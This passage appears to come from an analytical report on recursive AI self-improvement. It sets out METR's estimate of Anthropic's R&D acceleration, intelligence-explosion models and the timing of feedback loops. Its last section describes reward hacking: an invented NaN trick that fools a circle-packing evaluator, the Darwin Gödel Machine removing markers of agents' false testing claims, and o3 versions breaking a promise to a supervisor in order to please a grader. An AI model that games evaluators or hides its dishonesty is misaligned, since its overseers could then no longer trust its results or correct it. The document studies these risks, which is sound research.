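At Google, the clearest published case is still AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, although Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement with much more. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sounded more cautious at Davos earlier in 2026. According to Business Standard, he said that to improve itself in messy, real-world domains, AI still needed a reliable internal model of how the world works and a way to check whether a proposed change is an improvement. Code and mathematics have such checks, which helps explain why self-improvement has advanced furthest there.

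Elon Musk made the boldest claim in March 2026, when he said that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", with people gradually less involved, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* contrasts this with Microsoft, whose AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and does not have a high degree of autonomy. Suleyman's goal doesn't show how much Microsoft's current models help to build their successors, though AI was writing 20–30% of the company's code by 2025.

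The companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which has not happened yet. OpenAI uses it for a process in which AI helps develop more capable AI that can contribute to further advances, and calls the complete version "full RSI". Kavukcuoglu must also mean something broad, since people still do much of the work at Google DeepMind. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that in a loose sense it has gone on for years, because developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. Two companies doing the same work could therefore disagree about whether it is recursive self-improvement.

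### From more code to faster progress

AI's 80% share of the code, the eightfold increase in output and the faster pace of progress are different measures. A company can raise the share of code that AI writes without raising its output, and it can raise its output by much more than its pace of progress.

If AI writes 80% of a company's code, total output could be five times as high as before or unchanged, depending on whether people still write as much as they did or have handed 80% of their old work to AI. Even when output rises, much of the new code may be worth little. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

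Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. The simplest version assumes that research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and discussing results:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If C grows by a factor of M and N stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is √8, or about 2.8.

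This formula assumes a particular trade-off between code and other work, but Kwa found that changing this assumption makes little difference to the rise in output. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. They put the time they save into other work, and their output rises 2.75 times. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend more time coding, so a speedup of 4.8 times is enough, and output rises 2.9 times.

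The next step is from researchers to the company. R&D also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow just because people work faster. Kwa uses an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of R&D is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make R&D only about 1.8 times as fast. The first row below is Kwa's basic case, and the others put different assumptions into the same two formulas:

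| Assumption | Code per person | Research output per person | Speed of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| Coding took up 30% of researchers' time, not 50% | 8× | 1.9× | 1.4× |

The figure of 1.83 is a rough estimate from an experiment with older models, and Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent increase. The estimates could also err in the other direction. If AI makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, research output in the basic case rises to 3.2 times its old level. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5. Whichever figure is right, R&D could be less than twice as fast even with eight times as much code.

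### Measuring the pace directly

A better approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, which METR, an outside group, has done at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimates Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

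Anthropic staff using the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If everyone at the company were 12 times as productive, R&D would be almost four times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. The answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

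METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI's help. Most of that help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

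The attribution to AI is the weakest part of the estimate, because progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code at that point. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 too. The index may also overstate progress in general, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI training tends to improve those most.

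Still, METR's estimate is much better evidence than any count of lines of code that models help develop their successors, which then take over that work. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its staff used such models in their own research, so later models have probably replaced earlier ones in that research more than once. METR's evidence also makes it likely that the models' help sped up the development of their successors.

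### What the companies have not disclosed

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the fact of these redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

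That is a serious reason, but it leaves out which of Claude's contributions went into which model and how much each one helped, the details that matter most for understanding the loop. Google traced AlphaEvolve's saving to a single heuristic, but Anthropic's two reports and OpenAI's figures on agent use contain nothing similar.

METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the public version understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google, xAI or Microsoft has sped up by a similar amount.

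## How long a turn takes and whether gains compound

The table orders the main cases by how much time or work one turn takes. The cases at the bottom never completed a turn, because the model that received the training did not go on to run the search.

| System | What fed back | Searching model → trained model | Do the changes persist? | One turn | Reported gain | Second turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
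| ThetaEvolve | Scores of attempts, through RL | 1.5B and 8B models → themselves | In one test only | 512 attempts | Circle packing, 1.5B model: 2.03 → 2.35 | Yes, within a run |
| TTT-Discover | Scores of attempts, through RL | gpt-oss-120b → itself | No | 512 attempts | TriMul kernel: 2,061 → 1,203 microseconds | Yes, within a run |
| HarnessTTT | Scores of scaffolds, through RL | Qwen3.5-9B designer → itself | Not tested | 32 scaffolds | Circle packing: 2.370 → 2.636 | Yes, within a run |
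| EvoTune | Better and worse programs, through fine-tuning | 1B to 3.8B models → themselves | For one task | 3,200 outputs and fine-tuning | Bin packing gap: up to 14% smaller | Yes, within a run |
| HASE | Scaffold edits and scores, through RL | Qwen3-8B → itself | For one task | One phase | Heilbronn problem: 0.0219 → 0.0361 | Yes, within a run |
| Si and colleagues, RL | Results of experiments | Qwen3-30B → itself | Within the run | One batch of experiments | Average reward: 0.194 → 0.246, best ideas no better | Yes |
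| Darwin Gödel Machine | New agent code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet → no model | Code only | About 4 hours on average | SWE-bench: 20% → 50% | Yes, for code |
| SOAR | Relabelled attempts, through fine-tuning | 7B to 123B models → themselves | Across puzzles | Up to 2.4 million attempts and fine-tuning | 7B model on its own attempts: 14.3% → 19.9% | Yes, four rounds |
| AlphaEvolve | Kernel heuristic in the training code | Gemini 2.0 → later Gemini models | Yes | Months | Training time: 1% shorter | Not reported |
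| Anthropic's pipeline | Code, experiments, suggestions | Claude → later Claude models | Yes | Probably months | Pace of progress: about doubled, mostly due to AI | Very probably |
| Direct weight edits | Changes to the weights | Qwen3.5-27B → itself | Each session started afresh | No full turn | Mathematics: 57.2% → 63.8% at best | No |
| E-SPL | Evolved prompts, used during RL | DeepSeek-V3.1 → itself, except the copy that edits prompts | Yes | No full turn | AIME 2025: 56.3% → 60.6% | No |
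| A-Evolve-Training | Training recipe | Coding agents → Nemotron 30B | Recipe only | No full turn | Contest score: 0.80 → 0.86 | No |
| Si and colleagues, recipe search | Training recipes | Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5 → 124M and 1.5B models | Recipe only | No full turn | Pre-training time: 35.9 → 19.7 minutes | No |
| ASI-Evolve | Architectures, data rules, algorithms | Existing models → new models up to 14B | In the new models | No full turn | Best architecture: +0.97 points | No |
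| SIA | Scaffolds and scores | Claude Sonnet 4.6 → gpt-oss-120b | For one task | No full turn | Legal task: 50.0% → 70.1%, after training on the test questions | No |
| Evolution Fine-Tuning | Search records | 397B model → 2B to 9B models | Yes | No full turn | Average score: +1.6% to +10.2% | No |
| Large Discovery Models | Search records | Stronger models → Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | No full turn | Bits per byte: 0.9825 → 0.9788 | No |

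Among the loops that change weights, the fastest are also mostly the narrowest. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover update a model after every 512 attempts but work on one problem at a time. SOAR needs far more attempts per turn and improves a model across a class of puzzles. The loops at Google and Anthropic that reach a general-purpose commercial model take months per turn.

A short turn needs a quick test and a small training job, which are easiest to arrange for one well-defined problem. A model for general use has to learn from many kinds of data, and its developers have to check that it hasn't become worse at other tasks. Short turns can still bring broader gains. ThetaEvolve's saved checkpoint also searched better on unfamiliar tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fairly short turns and makes agents better at programming in general, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

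You can't rank the systems by their gains, because the gains are in different units. TTT-Discover cut a kernel's running time by 42%, but nobody has reported using that kernel to train the model that found it. The 1% cut for Gemini was in the model's training time.

### Where the time goes

A turn has five parts: searching (writing candidates), evaluating them, validating the winner, training, and deploying the changed model as the new searcher. The longest part depends on the kind of loop:

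| Kind of loop | Probable longest part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates on one problem | Search, or evaluation if tests are slow | TTT-Discover writes 512 attempts per update; one PACEvolve++ test can take 20 minutes |
| Fine-tuning on a model's own attempts | Search | Training is roughly 5% to 15% of SOAR's computation |
| Scaffold edits | Evaluation | Each new agent attempts dozens of programming tasks |
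| Searches for training recipes | Evaluation | Every test trains a model |
| Faster training code | Training and deployment | AlphaEvolve's search took days, but its feedback takes months |
| Development at large laboratories | Training and validation | Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic |

Recipe searches take much longer with larger models. Shi and colleagues needed several weeks to run four rounds with their 30-billion-parameter model. They also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human recipe to compare with at those sizes, so those runs show only that the process can finish.

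Turns can overlap. While one model trains, researchers can look for improvements to the next, so a company with a six-month turn might still add improvements every week. But an improvement can't help find others until a model that contains it is in use. Burtsev (2026) calculates the resulting limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Let R be how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces in the next turn, after allowing for research getting harder. However fast the research is, the effect of an extra gain can multiply by R at most once per turn. With R = 1.5 and a six-month turn, it grows by a factor of at most 2.25 a year. A three-month turn would raise that limit to about 5.

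### Repeated gains and accelerating gains

Suppose the first turn improves a system by 1%, and each later turn adds k times as much as the one before. After n turns, the gains add up to 1% × (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k), or n% if k = 1.

| k | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | After 20 turns | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | None |
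| 1.2 | 7.4% | 26% | 187% | None |

The system keeps improving in every row, but only in the last row is each gain larger than the one before. The total depends much less on whether you add or multiply the gains than on k. For k = 1.2, multiplying them raises the ten-turn figure from 26% to 29%.

The first few turns give little evidence of which row a system is in. After two turns, the totals for k = 0.8 and k = 1.2 are 1.8% and 2.2%, a difference smaller than the noise in most benchmarks. A loop whose turns take several months would take years to reach the tenth turn, while ten updates of ThetaEvolve need only 5,120 attempts.

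Acceleration over time also depends on how long each turn takes. If k is 0.9 but each turn takes 80% as long as the last, the gain per month rises by 12.5% every turn. The total gain still never exceeds 10%, so a loop can speed up for a while and achieve very little.

### What the experiments suggest about k

Nobody has published a measurement of k for a loop that retrains a general-purpose model. The smaller experiments allow rough estimates, mostly below 1. AlphaEvolve's kernel speedup cut training time by 1%. A second speedup of the same proportion would save about 0.8%, so k would be about 0.8 even if the second were as easy to find. SOAR's 14-billion-parameter model gained about 10 points in the first round and another 14 over the next three, which fits a k of about two-thirds. A-Evolve-Training's contest score rose by 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, but the agents doing the search received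 no training.

The first few rounds can be a misleading guide to later gains. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports 13 rounds of changes to the scaffold around a frozen 4-billion-parameter model. The first three rounds raised the model's score from 0.156 to 0.204, 0.221 and 0.225. Each gain after the first was about a quarter to a third of the previous one, which would put the limit barely above 0.225. The next two rounds produced nothing worth keeping, but a later version reached 0.305. The measurements are also noisy. Each score averages four attempts at each of 48 tasks, so the third gain amounts to about one extra success. When the researchers changed how much text the model could handle, the score of the 0.305 version fell to 0.269 with the same scaffold.

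For k to exceed 1, each new model must search enough better than the last to make up for the remaining improvements being harder to find. The evidence that better models search better is mixed. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 models on eight tasks, including planning routes and writing prompts. Models that did well without a search generally finished with better results, but models with almost the same starting ability often finished with very different results. DeepSeek-V3 was the best in the first generation but didn't make the largest gains after that.

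How often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its starting ability did. This is partly to be expected, because a search with more improvements tends to finish higher. More surprisingly, models that wrote more unusual solutions did no better. The successful models made frequent small improvements to solutions that already worked.

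A new model with higher benchmark scores may therefore be only slightly better at searching, unless its developers train it for that, as EvoTune does. But Zhang and colleagues mostly used models from 2023 to 2025 and only 300 candidates per search. When Si and colleagues ran longer searches for training recipes, only the strongest model kept finding better ideas.

### Measuring the loop at a large laboratory

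METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, which is consistent with a k above 1 but doesn't establish it. A new tool could double researchers' productivity once, and progress would then continue at the higher speed without accelerating further. The baseline may also be too low, since Infobae reports that METR thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 times speedup Anthropic published earlier because it includes unreleased models, so the difference isn't evidence of further acceleration.

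In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to estimate how much gains in AI ability raise the productivity of AI research. They measured ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reported productivity, they roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since the launch of coding agents. That would be about 60% of the required effect, though they think the figure has been rising. The paper came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

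Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test, until the other parts hold back progress. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing algorithms, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate by themselves, since the loop needs only those. The fast loops in the table would fit that pattern.

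Burtsev's formula is useful for seeing where the loop is weak:

R = χa/σ

Here a measures how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model, and σ measures how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, gains grow from cycle to cycle. In many of the academic experiments, χ is zero because nobody used the discovery to train the model that found it. A company could therefore strengthen its loop considerably by using more of its AI's discoveries in training, even without a smarter model.

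Burtsev also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. More researchers or chips can speed up development without changing R, while a loop with R just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. In one illustrative scenario where R never reaches 1, feedback still cuts the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Several companies that each have R below 1 could together form a self-amplifying system if they reuse each other's improvements.

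### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a later stage, in which AI does all the research on AI software and hardware stays fixed. In their example of the feedback, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers.

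If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. If this pattern continues, the times of all the doublings add up to 8 months, when the simple model predicts infinitely good software. Physical limits would stop a real system well before that.

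Eth and Davidson summarize this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If S is the level of software and E is the total effort, then S is proportional to E^r. AI does all the research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S. It follows that

growth rate of S = constant × S^(1 − 1/r)

The exponent is positive if r is above 1, so better software means faster growth. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last:

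| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Next three doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 61, 122 and 243 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 41, 55 and 74 days |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30, 30 and 30 days |
| 2 | 0.71 | 22, 15 and 11 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 19, 12 and 7.6 days |

If every turn took the same time, an r above 1 would appear as a k above 1. But progress can be very fast for a while even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, software would improve about 32-fold in the first 300 days.

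The formula also applies when people do the work, so past research provides estimates of r. Epoch AI compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of r to between 1 and 4 to account for better scaffolds, fine-tuning and new abilities, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware. These adjustments are mostly judgement and move the estimate about as much as the data do. The final range covers both a clear slowdown and a rapid acceleration. Eth and Davidson still think an explosion is fairly likely under their assumptions, but the evidence that r is above 1 with fixed hardware is weak.

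Another problem is that "software" covers two kinds of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates running the same AI with less computing from building AI that can do new research tasks. AlphaEvolve's kernel is clearly an efficiency gain. The paper also bases its conditions for an intelligence explosion on how quickly AI is automating research, which can already be observed, rather than assuming that AI does all of it.

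### The delay from retraining

Eth and Davidson's basic formula assumes that better software is available immediately, but some improvements require training a new model from scratch. Tom Davidson examined this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimated that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training time must also halve. Developers can achieve this with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time.

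The cycle therefore needs six doublings instead of five to become twice as fast, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is much larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very rapidly. For example, if the cycle would need only one doubling without retraining, it needs two with retraining.

Davidson's estimate of five is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a similar equation and finds that 8.5 doublings would make growth ten times as fast. That implies only about 2.6 doublings for each doubling of the pace of growth, so retraining would cause a larger delay relative to the total.

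Davidson also ran simulations that start when AI has just taken over all the research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the months until the model predicts infinite capability:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
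| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Training runs of 100 days make the process about three times as long, and runs of 30 days make it about twice as long. The delay is larger than in the theoretical result because the simulations begin when research is already very fast but training is still slow. If automation is gradual, companies have time to shorten their training runs. Gradual automation looks more realistic so far, because METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them.

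Part of the threefold delay in Forethought's simulations comes from doing less research, as well as from waiting for a new model. The version with retraining splits computing equally between research and training, while the version without it puts all computing into research.

A turn could take more or less time than the theoretical calculation suggests. Training a model with half as much arithmetic takes half the time only if the chips can still share the work efficiently. Companies also have to test and deploy each model, and those steps may not get shorter when training does. On the other hand, research can continue while a model trains, though the calculation treats the two as separate steps.

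Davidson put training runs at about three months in 2025 and the gap between leading models at one to two years. That gap may now be much shorter. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models within about four months of each other, which suggests that an improvement can now be used in a new model in less than a year.

Davidson's simulations leave out improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch, such as the fine-tuning in EvoTune and SOAR. These improvements could allow much faster progress, but SOAR's gains shrank within four rounds, so fine-tuning probably couldn't sustain that progress for long.

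### Compute, hardware and real-world tests

Training the final model uses a small part of a laboratory's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If thousands of AI researchers shared a fixed number of chips, many of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

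Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from each result. They could also test ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing.

Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that better algorithms cut the computing needed for small models by a factor of 1.5 a year, compared with 2.5 for the largest, so small experiments could miss much of the progress. Eth and Davidson acknowledge a related problem. Earlier researchers could pick the easiest improvements each time larger computers became available, but with fixed hardware, researchers would run out of easy improvements sooner.

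The amount of hardware won't stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because building chip factories, data centres and power supplies takes years.

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He argues that a system would have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in real-world settings. Computer systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades without leading to such self-improving AI.

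A limited period of acceleration doesn't seem to require better hardware. Software progress has been large on its own, and AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training on existing chips. Real-world testing is a more serious obstacle. A computer can check a circle packing almost instantly, but if a company needs 30 days to see how a model behaves with real users, smarter AI can't shorten that wait. Such a test sets a minimum length for every turn, which by Burtsev's argument limits how fast gains can compound.

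Diminishing returns will eventually stop any such loop, since fixed hardware can support only a limited level of intelligence. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above human ability. Burtsev adds that a new type of model could allow further improvements after the old ones run out, so progress might come in several bursts with slower periods between them. METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae it has low confidence in that conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times.

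### A scale for autonomy and forecasts of speed

In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a five-level scale for self-improving AI. As Live Science describes it, at the lower levels people direct most of the development. At higher levels, the AI increasingly identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At level 5, it also improves its method of self-improvement.

The scale measures how much of the process AI controls, not how much the system improves. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on AI agents that control physical systems, places its method at the first three levels even though the model's weights stay frozen. The self-modifying procedure in *Hyperagents* resembles part of level 5, also without training a model. A system could in principle reach the top level with a k of 0.5 and soon stop improving. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live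 Science that responsibility would pass to AI gradually, so it may never be clear which model was the last one built by people.

Forecasts of how soon this could happen vary widely. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the recent acceleration will continue, which the evidence on k can't yet support. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

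The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, but a shorter one than in 2025, when Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level AI was about three decades away. In November 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The 2040 median and the 20% chance are compatible, because a process that depends on k or r passing a threshold could plausibly take off within a few years or take much longer.

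## What can go wrong when the loop runs unchecked

Almost all of these loops rely on an automatic score, and the program that computes it can have bugs. A search that tests thousands of candidates has a good chance of finding a bug, and a candidate that exploits it can outscore every legitimate solution, which is called reward hacking. Developers can fix this by deleting the bad program from the database, as long as the model stays frozen. If they train the model on the search results, it becomes more likely to write similar programs, and deleting the original no longer fixes the problem.

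### How one bad program becomes a habit

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to the same circle-packing prompt. Fifteen are legitimate and score 2, while one exploits a bug and scores 10. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.94, so GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of 3.87 and each legitimate response −0.26. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the exploit and slightly away from the legitimate responses. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, the exploit would get the same advantage even if it had scored only 2.1.

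TTT-Discover's entropic objective is probably at least as vulnerable, because a successful hack looks just like the exceptional answers the objective is meant to reward.

How long a model's bad habit lasts depends on whether developers reuse the trained weights. TTT-Discover doesn't reuse them, so the habit ends with the run. EvoTune and SOAR start each round from the original weights. This removes the habit, but a cheating program that stays in the database can enter the next round's training data and bring it back. The risk is greatest when the trained model is a general-purpose one that helps build its successor.

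### Flaws that searches have already found

AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluator, but some of its programs have still received misleadingly high scores. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, some programs raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of value, while the scores of others rose gradually by chance, without real improvement.

This invented example applies a similar trick to the circle-packing rules. Programming languages have a value called NaN, for "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. Suppose a program gives every circle the position NaN and a radius of 1,000. The evaluator rejects a packing if the distance between two centres is less than the sum of their radii. Here the distance is also NaN, so "NaN is less than 2,000" is false and the evaluator finds no overlap. A similar check against the sides of the square also finds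 no problem, and 26 circles score 26,000. An evaluator that accepts a packing only if each distance is at least the sum of the radii would block the trick.

A flawed evaluator can mislead a search even if no program cleverly exploits it. *ThetaEvolve*, citing Wang and Tao (2025), reports several typos in AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the third autocorrelation inequality. These changed the mathematical problem, so a search could score well and still solve the wrong one. ThetaEvolve uses a corrected version, so its results on this problem aren't directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's. If a leading laboratory can make such mistakes on a short, precisely defined problem, evaluators for messier tasks probably contain more of them.

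According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*, the Darwin Gödel Machine developed ways to flag agents that falsely claimed to have tested their code. But in some cases it removed the markers that revealed the false claims without solving the underlying problem. This change affected only the agent's code, because the model was frozen.

In robotics, language models write reward functions that are then used to train a separate control network. One such system, Eureka, tries 16 reward functions per round and uses statistics from each training run to improve the next batch. These searches can outperform human experts, but *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) also describes failures. One reward function for folding a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it, and another search taught a robot to push an object it was supposed to pick up. These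 faulty reward functions affected the control networks trained on them, but not the language models that wrote them.

Models can also find loopholes during ordinary RL. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested models in four games with built-in flaws, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

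### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn one particular exploit, or it might learn to do whatever its grader rewards. The second would be more worrying because it could apply to any task. It is also hard to detect, because the model behaves as its developers intended whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by making the grader's preferences differ from users'. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies tend to write code in the style they associate with the grader, the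 model is seeking reward.

They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one RL run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Choices between those other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was strong on two of the four main tests, but weaker and less certain on the other two.

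Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents claim the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents claim the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

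The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so most of the gap comes from the drop to 9%. This suggests the late version could be honest, but mainly when it expected a reward for honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b (the model that TTT-Discover trains) that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. On one coding style, swapping the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the reward hacker's by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

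The o3 run resembles an evolutionary loop in that scores from automatic graders determined which outputs became more likely, but it was a long run and had no database of evolving programs. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover train on one problem for at most a few hundred steps, so their models seem more likely to learn a trick for that problem than a general tendency to produce whatever graders reward.

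RL does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not. That result may depend on how OpenAI trained o3.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it in some of Anthropic's real RL environments. Learning to hack these environments could make the model badly misaligned in much more general ways.

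A later Anthropic experiment was more reassuring. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated readily on graded tasks, but on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on such tasks only by telling it that they would grade it and making a grader clearly visible.

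That exception matters a lot for program search, where the evaluator grades everything the model does. A model could behave well in conversation and still cheat whenever it works on its successor's training code.

### Why traits that nobody rewards can spread

Training can also make a trait more common when it merely tends to occur in high-scoring outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. If the trait doesn't change as it is passed on, the equation is

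change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄

Here z is how strongly an output shows the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to have a higher w.

Suppose half of a model's programs skip a safety check. Nobody rewards skipping the check, but the programs that skip it happen to run faster. Training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the other programs by 0.8. The covariance between skipping the check and this multiplier is 0.1, and the mean multiplier w̄ is 1, so the share of programs that skip the check rises from 50% to 60%.

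The paper tested the equation on an artificial model small enough to calculate everything exactly. The reward never depended on the trait, but the trait spread when it was positively correlated with rewarded behaviour and declined when the correlation was negative. The equation predicted both changes very well.

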